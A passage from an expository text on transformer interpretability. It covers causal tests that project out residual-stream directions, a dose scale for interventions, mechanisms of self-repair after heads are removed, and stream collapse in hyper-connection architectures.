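The learned masks reproduced the model's predictions much better than keeping the same number of the strongest directions, meaning those with the largest singular values. In head 9.6, another mover head, the strongest direction responds 20 to 25 times as much to the first token as to later ones. This resembles the outlier channels and spikes that distort variance rankings. The seventh direction separates names from actions, and the 28th responds to names generally. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi did not follow any of these directions through later layers,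 so how long they persist is unknown.

### Testing a mode by changing it

The basic causal test of a mode removes it and checks what later layers do.

1. At layer l, replace the row h with h − (v·h)v, where v has length one. The coefficient along v is now zero.
2. Run the remaining layers and measure the change in the output.
3. Measure the coefficient along v at each later layer, and compare it with its value in the unaltered run.
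4. Repeat with random directions, and with other directions that have similar variance.

If the output changes much more than it does for the control directions, the later layers were using something along v. If the coefficient returns, they have written it again, perhaps from other directions in the same row or from the rows of earlier tokens.

Zero is often an unnatural value for a coefficient, which makes projection more drastic than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place different interventions on one scale. They compare a prompt whose coefficient is a with a matched prompt whose coefficient is a′ and whose answer is the opposite. Setting the coefficient to x then gives a dose of

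λ = (2x − a − a′) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 sets the coefficient to its value in the other prompt. For example, if the coefficient is 6 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one, a dose of −1 changes the true statement's coefficient from 6 to 2.

| Change to the true statement | New coefficient | Dose |
|---|---|---|
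| None | 6 | 1 |
| Replace with the average | 4 | 0 |
| Swap in the false statement's value | 2 | −1 |
| Project out | 0 | −2 |
| Add 4 | 10 | 3 |

In this example, projecting out the direction pushes the true statement past the usual value for a false one. Projecting it out of the false statement gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the statement's original signal. Subtracting the average first would avoid both effects.

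Projecting out a direction tests whether the output depends on its coefficient. Swapping the coefficient between two inputs tests whether the difference between them passes through that direction, while keeping the coefficient within its natural range. Adding the direction tests whether later layers respond to it, but a large addition can produce a response to a state that never occurs naturally.

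Swapping can also mislead by changing the output through a direction that doesn't distinguish the prompts. Suppose direction u differs between two prompts but later layers ignore it, while w affects the output but is the same in both prompts. Swapping the coefficient along the diagonal between u and w turns a difference of 2 in u into a change of 1 in each, and the change in w alters the output. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues compared their results with a published baseline. Swapping the inhibition subspaces removed 97.5% of the preference for the original name, while the baseline did not reduce it at all. However, the swap changed the answer in only 35% of cases, so other parts of the model probably help control the answer too.

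### Why behaviour recovers after a removal

Removing a component often harms a model less than the component's direct contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers during factual recall and saw another attention layer's effect grow, which surprised them because the model never faces such damage in normal use. Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary training text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Recovery occurred in many later layers, but it was incomplete, noisy and uneven across heads.

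One cause is the final normalisation. Suppose a row has length 10, and a head contributed a part of length 6 perpendicular to the rest, which has length 8. Removing the head makes the rest 25% larger after normalisation than it was with the head present. Every other contribution to the output grows by that amount, although the other components wrote the same vectors as before.

Later components can also appear to compensate for a removed head because they no longer have its output to erase. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the right token and later components respond by subtracting 6, for a net effect of 4. If a researcher removes the head, the later components also stop subtracting 6, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10. The 6-point difference looks like recovery, but no component has replaced the head's contribution.

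Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that this second mechanism explains self-repair. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later directions, which they had chosen because their output vectors related to words for truth or falsity. Over the natural range, a direction's contribution was close to a straight line,

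contribution = own part + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the directions and negative for 52 of these, meaning those 52 opposed the signal even in the unaltered model. Reversing the signal often made them support the right answer. This does not require a backup system, because opposing a wrong signal also supports the right answer. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others, explaining 0.65 to 0.91 of the variance, depending on the model.

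A straight line is evidence against these directions switching on only after damage. But the paper acknowledges that many smooth responses would look straight over a limited range, and the test covers only one task at one token position. The part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal could also reflect real backup. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar linear relationship between adjacent layers. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote part of the missing vector, especially early in the network.

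*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives evidence that later components respond to the loss of earlier heads through more than one mechanism. One experiment removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one after another. Components that suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it, and backup heads responded more strongly. A second experiment kept the retrieval heads but blocked their direct output from reaching selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads did not respond. The backup response must therefore depend on something other than this direct input, such as a change passed on by intermediate components.

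None of these forms of recovery shows that the original mode persisted. Projection sets the coefficient along v to zero, so any later component along v must be new. The output can also recover while the coefficient stays at zero. A mode may persist in the unaltered model even if no later layer would rebuild it after removal. Persistence therefore has to be measured in the unaltered run, and removing the mode then tests whether the model uses what persisted.

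### Replacing the single skip path

Ordinary transformers carry every direction forward by default, so they cannot show how much persistence depends on this arrangement. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single stream with several and let training decide how to mix them. For one token, let X hold one row per stream. A layer then computes

X(l+1) = A·X(l) + w·f(r·X(l)),

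where r combines the streams into the layer's input, w distributes the output among them, and A mixes the existing streams. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is the ordinary residual update.

Without a limit on A, repeated mixing can make the streams grow or shrink rapidly. A later version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the entries of A to be nonnegative and each row and column to sum to approximately 1. Mixing then leaves the sum of the streams almost unchanged, so the sum still has a skip path, and only the differences between streams can fade. If two streams each keep 90% of their content and exchange 10% at each layer, mixing reduces their difference by 20% per layer, which halves it about every three layers.

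Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) examined trained models of this kind in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, a workshop paper. Their main models had four streams and 120 or 360 million parameters. The streams mixed substantially in the earliest layers, but A was close to the identity matrix in most later ones. One stream came to supply most of each layer's input, receive most of its output and have the largest norm. A crosscoder also assigned most features to that stream from layer 4 onwards. This last result depends partly on the norms, because the method assigns a feature to the stream where its column is longest, and a stream with a larger norm tends to have longer columns.

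The dominance was strongest with two streams but still present with sixteen. To test whether the mixing was necessary, Alimaskina and colleagues trained versions with A fixed to the identity except in every sixth layer. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. But on a different collection of web text, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15, so the mixing did sometimes improve prediction.

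These models could replace the simple skip path but mostly ended up close to it. This may be because carrying directions forward unchanged is useful, but optimisation could also be responsible. All streams start as identical copies, and a small early advantage for one can reinforce itself as its norm grows. Giving each copy slightly different learned scales reduced the imbalance and lowered perplexity on the main data to 25.65 and 24.29, which supports this explanation. Mixing also increased slowly with more training, so the near-identity pattern may be partly due to short runs.

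The experiments measured how the streams exchange content, not how long individual directions last. Adding a direction to one stream and tracking it in all of them would show whether it persists because the skip path carries it or because later layers rewrite it. If the streams mix strongly and the direction still stays concentrated in its original stream, later layers must be writing it there again.
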